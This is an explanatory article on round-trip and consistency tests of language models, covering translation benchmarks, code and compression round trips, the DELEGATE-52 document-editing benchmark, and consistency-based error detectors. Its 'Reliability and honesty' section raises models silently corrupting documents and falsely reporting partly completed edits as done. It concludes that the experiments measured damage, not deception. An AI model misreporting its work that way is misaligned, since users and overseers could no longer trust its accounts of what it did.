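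To support this, they tested three open models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and compared the results with ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers. The models' LMArena ranking had a correlation of −0.09 with their ranking on MT-AIME24, a set of translated competition mathematics problems, and −0.26 with their ranking on INCLUDE, a multiple-choice test of regional knowledge. Both tests correlated much better with English tests of the same skills, at 0.94 and 0.83. When the researchers sorted one model's errors in 11 languages, they found mostly faulty reasoning or missing facts, and few misunderstood questions.

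Round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the LMArena ratings. The two rankings differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair, but they covered six variants of just three models. The scores also came from simple round trips through seven widely spoken languages, while the researchers' new benchmark, Lost in Translation (LiT), uses a harder test.

LiT translates 200 English texts through each of eight four-language chains and then back into English. One chain runs through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and another through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The texts include academic abstracts, slang, and passages whose meaning depends on implication or politeness. A judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the final English text with the original and deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes if it scores at least 80.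 The table shows the pass rates of six of the 22 model configurations, with the chains grouped by how much training data exists for their languages.

| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains | All eight chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.0% | 94.7% | 59.2% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B (without reasoning) | 89.0% | 81.3% | 32.0% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (with reasoning) | 89.5% | 82.0% | 28.0% | 71.3% |
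| GLM-5 (with reasoning) | 89.8% | 80.0% | 18.8% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (without reasoning) | 81.3% | 57.7% | 1.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-30B (without reasoning) | 42.3% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% |

A chain involves five translations. If each one independently preserved the meaning 90% of the time, only 59% of texts would keep their meaning through the whole chain, which is about Gemini-3-Flash's pass rate on the low-resource chains. The final score does not show which languages caused the errors.

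Skorobogat and colleagues tested whether Somers's objections still apply by running the chains on another 60 sentences containing idioms, ambiguous words and other features that should make round trips misleading. Models ranked in much the same order as on the main benchmark, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96 depending on the type of text. But this result compares one set of round-trip scores with another, and both could contain false passes.

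The researchers also report that when told to translate faithfully, models reproduced awkward phrasing instead of improving it. Oksanen's experiment suggests that this faithfulness depends on training, since the fine-tuned model restored the original wording even though it was told not to correct anything.

A second benchmark, which Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) describe in *M-GATE*, sends English texts into one language at a time and back, for 29 languages. A low score therefore points to a particular language. The two benchmarks also differ in how they judge and validate the results:

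| | LiT | M-GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | One model, with other judges used to check the results | A panel of models from three providers |
| Comparison with people | LMArena users' votes on models' answers | Professional annotators' assessments |
| Bias check | Whether changing the judge changes the scores or rankings | How much judges favour their own output |

Annotators' assessments check a judge more directly than LMArena votes do, because the votes reflect everything that users like or dislike about an answer. In both benchmarks, the judge compares two English texts. Scoring a round trip through Dzongkha, for example, therefore requires no ability in Dzongkha, but the comparison does not include the Dzongkha translation itself.

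Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models and also found lower scores for languages with less training data, though the gap was narrowing with newer models. In their tests, step-by-step reasoning reliably improved translation, whereas in LiT it helped mainly in low-resource languages and often worsened translations of informal text.

M-GATE also tests whether models can tell if sentences in each language are grammatical. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and many models that translated competently scored close to chance. These scores understate the models' ordinary ability, because linguists chose sentences that were especially hard for models. Even so, a model that does well on round trips through a language may be poor at judging whether its own sentences in that language are correct.

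### What back-translation does for people

Seeing a back-translation can make people more confident in a translation without improving it. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), Zouhar, Novák and colleagues asked 52 English speakers to write messages for translation into Czech or Estonian. Participants could revise their messages before submitting them. Seeing a back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers' ratings of the translations did not change significantly. Across the whole experiment, users' confidence correlated only weakly with overall quality (0.14).

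Users' revisions help explain this. When back-translation was the only aid, the translations matched the typed text better after users revised it, by 0.33 points, but the typed text matched the intended message less well, by 0.24 points.

Back-translation seems more useful when someone has to accept or reject a finished translation. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) had physicians decide whether to show patients machine-translated emergency department discharge instructions. Some received quality estimates, which are automatic predictions of how good a translation is, and these helped them rely on translations when appropriate. Back-translation helped physicians detect more of the clinically harmful errors, which quality estimates alone often missed. According to Oksanen's summary of the study, these errors included a critical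 one in an instruction for a high-risk medication.

Oksanen also describes an experiment by Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) in which people who spoke only English decided whether Spanish translations were fit to share. Back-translation improved their decisions more than any of the other three kinds of feedback. It led to over-reliance in 7.2% of cases, compared with 13.3% for explanations written by a language model. These studies used general translation systems, so the benefit may not extend to a back-translator fine-tuned on the kind of document it checks.

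### From an average to a single translation

Comparing systems involves averaging over many sentences, so chance errors in the backward step largely cancel out. Wrong translations that pass the test distort the ranking only if they help some systems more than others, as copying did. Someone checking a single translation has no such average, so they need to know how often a wrong translation would pass.

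The likelihood ratio expresses this as how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose a reader of one of Oksanen's manuals sees "must" in the back-translation and wants to know whether the translation says "must" too. Assume a correct translation comes back with "must" 95% of the time. When the translation had weakened "must", the original model restored it in 3% of cases, so the ratio is 0.95/0.03, or about 32. The fine-tuned model restored it in 62% of cases, so its ratio is about 1.5.

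Suppose one obligation in 20 is mistranslated. Among those that come back with "must", about one in 600 will be wrong if the original model does the back-translation, and about one in 30 if the fine-tuned model does. Yet fine-tuning had raised the model's score on COMET, a standard measure of translation quality, from 80.0 to 84.9. A manufacturer that chose its back-translator by COMET score would have picked the fine-tuned model, which hid more errors.

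## What do round trips through code and documents show about a model's understanding?

Translation often loses information, but lossless compression keeps everything needed to rebuild the original file. A program can then compare the rebuilt copy with the original character by character. If a model compresses a file correctly but fails to decompress it, lost information can't be the cause, because the recovery ceiling (the best result any decoder could achieve) is 100%. Researchers have built round trips through code and office documents that come close to this ideal. Some have concluded from the failures that models do not really understand the code they appear to run.

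### Describing code and rebuilding it

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) introduced the approach for code. The approach comes from property-based testing, in which programmers check rules that should hold for every input, such as that compressing and then decompressing data returns the same data.

In one round-trip test, a model describes part of a program in at most 128 characters. The researchers replace that part with the description, written as a comment, and ask the same model to write the missing code. The new code passes if the program's unit tests (automatic checks of what the code does) still succeed. The description can omit variable names and layout without affecting the result, because the tests check only behaviour.

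A model can sometimes guess the missing code from the code around it. The researchers therefore also measure how well it does when a generic comment ε, "TODO: Implement.", replaces the description, and subtract that score:

lift = average of sim(x, g(f(x))) − average of sim(x, g(ε))

Here sim is 1 if all the unit tests pass and 0 otherwise. The table shows five of the seven models the researchers tested on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The ordinary score is the share of problems a model solves from the benchmark's own descriptions.

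| Model | Ordinary score | Round trip | Generic comment only | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% | −0.2 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4% | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3% | 31.7% | 11.0% | 20.7 |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 63.4% | 34.8% | 15.2% | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 75.6% | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 |

Round-trip scores correlated with ordinary scores at 0.96 across the seven models. But PaLM 2-S did no better with its own descriptions than with the generic comment, so its few passes are not evidence that it could explain the code. A model could also pass by copying the code into its description, although Allamanis and colleagues think this is unlikely in models with ordinary training.

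### Running a compression algorithm by hand

A verbal description leaves some freedom, whereas a given compression program has only one correct output for each input. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, used such programs to build a stricter benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval. A model receives the Python code for an algorithm and an input, and has to state the result without running or writing any code. The benchmark uses four algorithms:

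- *Run-length encoding* replaces each run of a repeated character with the character and a count, so "aaabbbcc" becomes "a3b3c2".
- *LZW* builds a dictionary of character sequences as it reads the text, and outputs their dictionary numbers.
- *Arithmetic coding* turns the whole text into one number between 0 and 1 by repeatedly narrowing an interval.
- *Huffman coding* gives common characters short strings of bits and rare characters longer ones.

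Each algorithm provides four tasks, because the model must either encode or decode, and the prompt shows either the encoder or the decoder. A model that must decode but sees only the encoder has to work out the inverse. The 250 inputs range from a few characters to several hundred and include repetitive strings, server logs, configuration files and small tables. The researchers tested 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters, none of them among the leading models of 2026.

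The strongest model was QwQ-32B, which its developers had trained to reason step by step. The table shows how often at least one of its five attempts was correct, before and after the researchers fine-tuned it on written accounts of the algorithms running.

| Algorithm | Encode, encoder shown | Encode, decoder shown | Decode, decoder shown | Decode, encoder shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6% → 80.0% | 66.8% → 86.0% | 53.2% → 76.5% | 61.2% → 86.0% |
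| LZW | 18.0% → 87.5% | 18.7% → 87.5% | 12.6% → 62.5% | 15.4% → 62.5% |
| Arithmetic | 27.6% → 78.6% | 41.6% → 84.6% | 2.3% → 30.8% | 2.9% → 23.1% |
| Huffman | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 7.9% → 35.0% | 11.1% → 50.0% |

Neither encoding nor decoding was easier for every model. In run-length encoding with the matching function shown, eight models encoded better, six decoded better, and one failed at both.

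Results on the arithmetic coding tasks are harder to interpret than those on the others. The encoder outputs a single Python number, which holds about 53 bits. A hundred characters drawn evenly from a set of 16 carry about 400 bits, so no decoder could recover most such texts, even with the character counts it also receives. Encoding may be easier than it looks. In the settings for one experiment, Maveli and colleagues count a number as an exact match if it is within 0.001 of the right one. With the same 16 characters, the first three characters of a text are enough to get that close. The researchers attribute QwQ-32B's much lower scores on decoding to fragile arithmetic, but lost information and lenient scoring may also have contributed.

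The researchers describe the gains from fine-tuning as modest, although the LZW encoding score rose from 18.0% to 87.5% with fewer than 100 training examples per algorithm. The scores before and after fine-tuning are only roughly comparable. The later test sets appear to have been small (30.8% is what 4 correct answers out of 13 would give), and the researchers had filtered out inputs with very long execution records. If the test items came from the same filtered pool, they were probably easier than average.

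Training in step-by-step reasoning helped too. QwQ-32B, which had this training, scored 57.6% on run-length encoding with the encoder shown, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is the same size and divides text into tokens in the same way, scored 26.4%. Self-criticism helped less. QwQ-32B reviewed and revised its answers to some of the arithmetic coding items in two rounds, and most of the improvement came in the first. The procedure stopped as soon as an answer was correct, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one, as it might in practice.

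### Does failure to invert expose template matching?

Maveli and colleagues argue that a model can often predict a function's output by matching patterns, but can't work back from the output to the input that way. When a model fails to recover the original input, they take this as a sign that its success at predicting the output was fragile and came from "template matching" and memorised functions.

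Supporting this claim would require cases in which a model encoded an input correctly and then failed to decode it. But the benchmark scores its four tasks separately and reports no combined score. As defined, decoding also starts from the correct compressed version, so the model never has to read its own output. This makes the benchmark closer to four one-way tests than to a round trip.

The separate scores fit the claim poorly for the best models. Before fine-tuning, QwQ-32B did at least as well on all four algorithms when it was given the opposite function, though it should have done worse if inversion were the main obstacle. Its scores depended much more on whether it had to produce the compressed version or the original. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, showed the same pattern with one small exception. The claim fits some other models better. When deepseek-coder-33b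 was given the decoder instead of the encoder, its run-length encoding score fell from 9.6% to 0.8%.

Success at inversion is not strong evidence of understanding either, because these are all textbook algorithms and a model may recognise the encoder and recall the standard decoder.

A simpler explanation for the failures is that long, exact calculations tend to go wrong in either direction. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent. It will complete 20 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 300 steps only about 22%.

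Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Accuracy fell with length for every algorithm except Huffman coding, and nearly all models failed at arithmetic coding on texts longer than 100 characters. Of the 19 models analyzed, 18 solved a run-length task with the ten letters "QWERTYUIOP", but none solved the tasks with several long DNA sequences. The prompts also included an instruction to leave out any reasoning, which would especially handicap models that do not reason before they answer.

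The Huffman results were close to zero even for short inputs, so length does not explain them. Maveli and colleagues attribute the low results to the algorithm's complexity, since it has to build a tree from the character counts and then produce codes of varying lengths.

A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by inventing unfamiliar algorithms that need as many steps as the familiar ones. If models rely on templates, their accuracy should drop sharply on the new algorithms. If they make occasional errors at each step, accuracy should change little. Without such a comparison, the failures show that these models are unreliable at long calculations, but don't show how the models reach correct answers.

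### Editing documents and undoing the edits

Many people ask models to reorganise documents, and Laban and colleagues designed their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, around edits of this kind. It contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each set has five to ten pairs of opposite instructions.

In one example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and later merges them in date order. When an edit would otherwise destroy information, such as the original order of a document's sections, the instructions require the model to record that information in a separate file so that the original can be fully recovered.

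The researchers chained ten round trips, making 20 edits, and compared the document with the original after each round trip. The table shows the average similarity for 11 of the 19 models, where 100 is a perfect match. A critical failure is a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
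| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 60.7% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 53.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 61.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 79.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 | 85.8% |
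| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models averaged about 75 after 20 edits, which is the basis for Laban and colleagues' statement that the leading models of the time corrupted a quarter of a document's content. A shorter test would have missed some large differences between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but finished 16 points apart.

Sudden, critical failures accounted for 81% to 97% of each model's total loss, while many other round trips returned the document almost intact. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the leading models mainly kept it but introduced errors, which a user may find harder to notice.

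The damage also slowed over time. If GPT 5.4 had kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip, its final score would have been about 56 (100 × 0.943¹⁰) instead of 71.5. One possible reason is that most document sets had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so the models repeated some edits, and there may be less left to damage when an edit is repeated. But GPT 5.4's score kept falling in a longer run of 100 edits, reaching 58.7.

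As with compression, longer inputs led to more errors. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant documents from the prompt raised its score on the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. The four GPT models tested with tools for running code and editing files scored about 6 points lower on average than they did without them, although the researchers used only a basic set-up.

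Results also varied greatly between fields. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models met this standard, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 fields.

### Do errors survive the way back?

These scores depend on five assumptions, which Laban and colleagues list in an appendix:

| Assumption | Support |
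|---|---|
| The model has no memory of earlier edits | Every edit runs in a new session |
| The model really attempts each edit | GPT 5.4 judged a sample of the edits |
| Each edit changes existing content and does not merely add to it | Rules for writing the instructions |
| The order of the round trips does not matter | Rules for writing the instructions |
| Errors survive the backward step | Argument and manual inspection |

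The last assumption matters most and has the weakest support. It is that the backward step does not accidentally correct a faulty document and almost never introduces an error that exactly cancels an earlier one. Laban and colleagues argue that cancellation is improbable because models' outputs are partly random and their errors do not systematically offset one another. They also inspected documents by hand and report that low scores consistently reflected real loss or corruption.

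But an error that disappears on the way back produces a high score, so inspecting low scores cannot reveal it. To find it, someone would have to read the intermediate documents from round trips that scored well.

In the accounting example, such an error could easily go undetected. If the model puts a train ticket in the file for office supplies and later merges all the files by date, the ticket returns to its proper place, and the round trip scores 100 even though the split was wrong. No second mistake is needed to cancel the first, because a merge by date doesn't depend on which file the ticket was in. Somers found the same kind of false pass in translation. Repairs can also be systematic, as when Oksanen's fine-tuned translator restored weakened obligations.

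GPT 5.4 judged a sample of the edits. In round trips that scored at least 98, it judged that 9.5% of the steps had carried out only part of the instruction, which Laban and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated their scores. However, GPT 5.4 judged only whether the model had attempted the edit, so it could have missed edits that the model attempted in full but got wrong.

False passes would raise the scores, so the finding that models damage documents still holds, but a high score is weaker evidence that a model can be trusted. For example, a model could qualify as "ready" for accounting while repeatedly putting expenses in the wrong files.

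The study that introduced *ConsistencyChecker* gives weak further evidence that later steps can repair earlier errors. In its tests, a model takes a text through several different round trips, then does the same with each result. With three languages, this produces 3 results, then 9, then 27. In the programming version, the model might rewrite a multiplication as repeated addition and then change it back. The researchers then compare the outputs of the original and final programs on 20 test inputs.

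After three round trips, GPT-4o-mini had the highest of eight translation scores (98.0), and Qwen-2.5-32B had the highest programming score (85.1). Scores usually fell as the chains grew longer, but LLaMA-3.1-70B's programming score was higher after three round trips than after two. The researchers suggest the model may have fixed bugs from earlier steps. The rise could also be chance, since the BLEU score for the programs' outputs rose from 58.3 to 61.2, with standard deviations of 1.9 and 3.0.

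A tree also makes it easier to see which transformation caused the damage. In one case, Qwen-2.5-7B translated a paragraph of about 290 tokens into French and back, and the result was about 40 tokens long. The German and Spanish branches from the same paragraph stayed close to the original.

### Reliability and honesty

All of these tests measure how reliably a model carries out a task. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* likewise describes the DELEGATE-52 study as a controlled evaluation of how well information survives. The tests don't involve asking a model what it believes or varying its motive to mislead, so a low score is not evidence of dishonesty. Laban and colleagues write that models "silently corrupt documents", but the experiments measured the damage, not any attempt to hide it.

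If a model reported completing an edit that it had not completed, that would raise a separate question of honesty. There were many chances for such false reports in DELEGATE-52, since GPT 5.4 classified 16.7% of the sampled steps as only partly carried out. In the main experiments, however, the researchers scored the documents, not what the models said about their work.

RoundTripCodeEval comes closer to measuring this. In the self-criticism experiment, QwQ-32B ended each review of its own answer with a verdict of KEEP or REVISE. If it chose KEEP for a wrong answer, it endorsed its own mistake. Maveli and colleagues report how the revisions changed accuracy, but not how often the verdicts were right. Those figures would mainly have tested self-knowledge, because a model can sincerely choose KEEP when it has not noticed its mistake. Showing dishonesty would also require evidence that the model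 had recognised the mistake.

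## Are a model's consistent answers more likely to be true?

A program can check whether a file survived compression and decompression, but most factual questions have no such check. To catch a model's errors without an answer key, researchers often ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The strength of that evidence depends on how often each answer is right and whether the answers tend to be wrong on the same questions.

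### The reasoning from agreeing witnesses

Suppose two witnesses each answer a question correctly with probability p, independently of each other, and a witness who is wrong picks one of k wrong answers at random. Both give the right answer with probability p². Both give the same wrong answer with probability k × ((1 − p)/k)², which equals (1 − p)²/k. The probability that an agreed answer is right is therefore

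P(right | agree) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/k)

With p = 0.6 and k = 10, the probability that an agreed answer is correct is 0.36/0.376, or about 96%. Agreement is strong evidence here because two mistaken witnesses rarely choose the same one of ten wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer (k = 1), so the probability drops to 69%.

In the formula, agreement raises the probability above p only if each witness does better than a random guess, which means p must be greater than 1/(k + 1). In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche describes the general result that agreement does not make a claim more probable unless the witnesses have some credibility of their own.

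Independence matters just as much. If the second witness always repeats the first, their agreed answer is still right only 60% of the time. If the second witness copies the first witness's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently, an agreed answer is right 70% of the time.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be strong evidence that they are true, or no evidence at all. Each answer is a separate random draw from the same fixed probabilities, so more draws give a better estimate of those probabilities but don't show whether the most likely answer is true. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time overall. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every question and its errors vary, agreement is strong evidence. But if it always answers 60% of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others, its answers agree every time and are still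 right only 60% of the time, so agreement adds no evidence.

Philosophers have asked more broadly whether different claims are more likely to be true when they fit together. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann consider reports from independent, partly reliable sources. They prove that no ranking of all sets of claims by coherence can guarantee that more coherent reports deserve more confidence when all else is equal.

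In an invented example, three independent witnesses each vouch for one of three claims. A reliable witness is five times as likely to vouch for a true claim as for a false one, and a weak witness is 1.25 times as likely.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reports: all three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| Before the reports: exactly one false | 30% | 0% |
| Before the reports: exactly two false | 0% | 90% |
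| Before the reports: all three false | 60% | 0% |
| After reliable witnesses vouch for them: all true | 61% | 74% |
| After weak witnesses vouch for them: all true | 15.5% | 14.8% |

Set B deserves more confidence if the witnesses are reliable, and set A deserves slightly more if they are only weakly reliable. Coherence is supposed to depend only on the claims, so ranking either set as more coherent gives the wrong order in one of the two cases. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2004) avoids this problem by constructing a partial ranking that leaves such pairs unranked. These results still depend on the witnesses being independent, and a single model's answers to related questions may all rest on the same mistake.

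### What disagreement can rule out

Disagreement supports firmer conclusions than agreement does. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that two experts who give different answers on a test cannot both be entirely correct. If they agree on every answer, they could both have any score, from all correct to all wrong.

Suppose two judges disagree on 20 of 100 questions. At least one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so they make at least 20 errors between them, and their average accuracy is at most 90%. This holds however competent they are and however closely their errors are linked. If they agree on all 100 questions, their average accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

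Corrada-Emmanuel uses a more elaborate version of this reasoning to build alarms for models that grade other models. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of human experts each judged 25 pairs of answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. GPT-4 chose three ties and the experts ten. From each grader's verdict totals alone, Corrada-Emmanuel calculated that the two graders could not both be more than about 46% accurate on all three kinds of verdict, whatever the right verdicts were.

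This is compatible with the 96% from the witness formula. That figure depends on assumptions about how errors arise, and a tester without an answer key usually cannot check those assumptions.

### From repeated answers to rebuilt questions

Three older methods all compare repeated answers to the same question:

- *Majority voting*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a model reason through a problem several times and takes the most common final answer.
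- *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) collects one main answer and several extra ones. In one version, a language model judges whether each extra answer supports each sentence of the main one, and the method averages the verdicts.
- *Semantic entropy* (Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they are spread: H = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), where P(c) is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" have an entropy of 0 bits, while five for "Paris" and five for "Lyon" have an entropy of 1 bit.

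Voting makes a model's most common answer even more common, whether or not it is right. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Researchers have also used consistency to search for beliefs inside a model, and have trained models to report their consistency as confidence.

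Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, replaced repeated answers with a true round trip, in which a model rebuilds the question from the answer. They took the idea from interrogations, where repeated interviews test whether a person's story stays the same. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads a few example questions with their answers, then answers a new question, such as which actors appeared in a particular film.
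2. The tester reverses the examples so that each answer comes before its question, and puts the model's new answer at the end.
3. The same model, a different model or a group of models proposes the missing question. Each model makes five attempts, with a randomness setting that rises from 0.6 to 0.92.
4. An embedding model turns every question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The tester averages the similarity between the original question and the attempts, and flags the answer as a likely error if the average is below 0.91.

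The researchers chose the threshold using a separate set of similar and dissimilar questions, so the method needs no labelled answers from the task itself. They tested it on GPT-3 and two Llama-2 models with questions about films, books and capital cities. The models made many errors. For example, 87% of Llama-2 7B's cast lists were counted as wrong because they overlapped with the true list by less than 80%.

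The table reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Model that answered | Topic | Same model rebuilds the question | All three models rebuild it | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Films | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 |
| GPT-3 | Books | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 |
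| Llama-2 7B | Films | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Llama-2 7B | Books | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Llama-2 13B | Films | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 |
| Llama-2 13B | Books | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 |

When a model rebuilt its own questions, the method's advantage over SelfCheckGPT was small, and in one case negative, although Yehuda and colleagues describe the improvement over other methods as sizeable. The gain was larger for the Llama-2 models when other models also rebuilt the questions. Part of that gain probably came from GPT-3's better knowledge. On Llama-2 7B's answers about books, using GPT-3 alone to rebuild the questions gave a score of 0.828, slightly higher than using all three models together. The method scored at least 0.95 on the Llama-2 models' answers about capitals, but so did a simple comparison of the question's wording with the answer's.

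The researchers acknowledge three weaknesses in the test. Different questions can have the same answer, so a correct answer may lead back to a different question and fail. A model can also make the same mistake in both directions, linking a film to a false cast and the false cast back to the film, and so pass with a wrong answer. Finally, a cast list with one invented actor still identifies the film, so the test misses the error.

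The idea came from catching liars, but the experiments tested only whether the models' answers were correct, not whether the models believed them.

### Errors that repeat

Yehuda and colleagues noticed that SelfCheckGPT often failed because the extra answers contained the same mistake as the main one. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Asked three times whether 3691 is a prime number, a model said no each time, although the number is prime. It said yes to all three reworded versions of the question. Comparing only the verdicts also hid the fact that the original answers gave different reasons. Two claimed that 3691 was divisible by 7 and 13, and one claimed that it was divisible by 7 and 19.

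A model's main answer can also be right while answers sampled with more randomness are wrong, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement among answers is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common repeated mistakes are. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 random samples all match it in meaning. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

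A larger model's consistent answers can be more trustworthy than a smaller model's even if a consistency check misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions and is consistently right on 40, consistently wrong on 10 and variable on 50, with 30 of the variable answers wrong. A larger model is consistently right on 75, consistently wrong on 10 and variable on 15, with 8 of the variable answers wrong. The share of consistent answers that are right rises from 80% to 88%, while the share of all errors that a consistency check would miss rises from 25% to 56%.

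Tan and colleagues then tested four types of error detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the models and both sets of questions.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | How probable the model finds its own wording | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-judgement | The probability the model gives to "True" when asked about its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
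| Semantic entropy | The spread of meanings across samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | A small network trained to spot errors from the model's internal states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe with a second model | The same, plus another model's internal states on reading the answer | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The probes in the table were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, because every self-consistent error has an entropy near zero while some correct answers vary. It can therefore rate correct answers as more likely to be wrong than the errors. The probes performed worse but were still useful, so the models' internal states contained some sign of error that the repeated answers did not.

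The improvement from a second model fits the reasoning about witnesses. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A larger second model may also help because it knows more. Tan and colleagues separated the two explanations by pairing Qwen2.5-7B with each of two small models whose probes were equally accurate on their own. Adding the one from the same family raised the score from 0.825 to 0.836, and adding the one from a different family raised it to 0.845. The difference is small, but it suggests that a second model's independence helps, as well as its knowledge. Other researchers have found that leading models often make highly correlated mistakes, so a second model's errors are not always independent of the first's.

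### Do error detectors measure truth or stability?

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) argue that common hallucination detectors respond to whether an answer is stable, not whether it is correct. They gave 16 models, released between 2021 and 2024, multiple-choice questions in several equivalent forms, such as with the options reordered. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but individual answers did. On medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35%, but Llama2 changed its answer to about 60% of the questions and Llama3 to 31%.

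The researchers called an answer stable if two randomly chosen forms of the question had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice. They then tested whether four detection scores, including an adapted SelfCheckGPT, differed between stable and unstable answers and between right and wrong ones, using three sets of questions. The difference between stable and unstable answers was statistically significant in 11 of 12 tests, and the difference between right and wrong answers in six of 12.

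The detectors therefore tracked stability more closely than correctness, but the researchers' statement that the detectors pick up consistency "not correctness" is too strong, because the results depended on the type of question. On TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, none of the four scores significantly separated right answers from wrong ones, though all four separated stable answers from unstable ones. These are the questions on which a model is most likely to repeat a popular falsehood it has learned.

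Ganesh and colleagues also found that a search system can make a model's answers inconsistent. When they let models consult Wikipedia passages, more answers became reliably correct, but some previously stable errors began to vary because the system retrieved different passages for different wordings of the same question.

### Contradictions around correct answers

Inconsistency can also be a poor sign of error. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. Some reformulations reverse the answer and others keep it the same, as when "Is it true that cats are mammals?" becomes "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" A model passes a family of five questions only if it answers all five correctly.

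| Model | Original question correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen call the second column consistency, although a model that was consistently wrong would also fail. That makes little difference for GPT-5.4-mini, because in 97% of the families it failed, it answered the original question correctly and got at least one reformulation wrong, which is a real contradiction. These cases make up 38.6% of all families. Someone who distrusted the model's original answer whenever its answers contradicted each other would almost always have rejected a correct answer.

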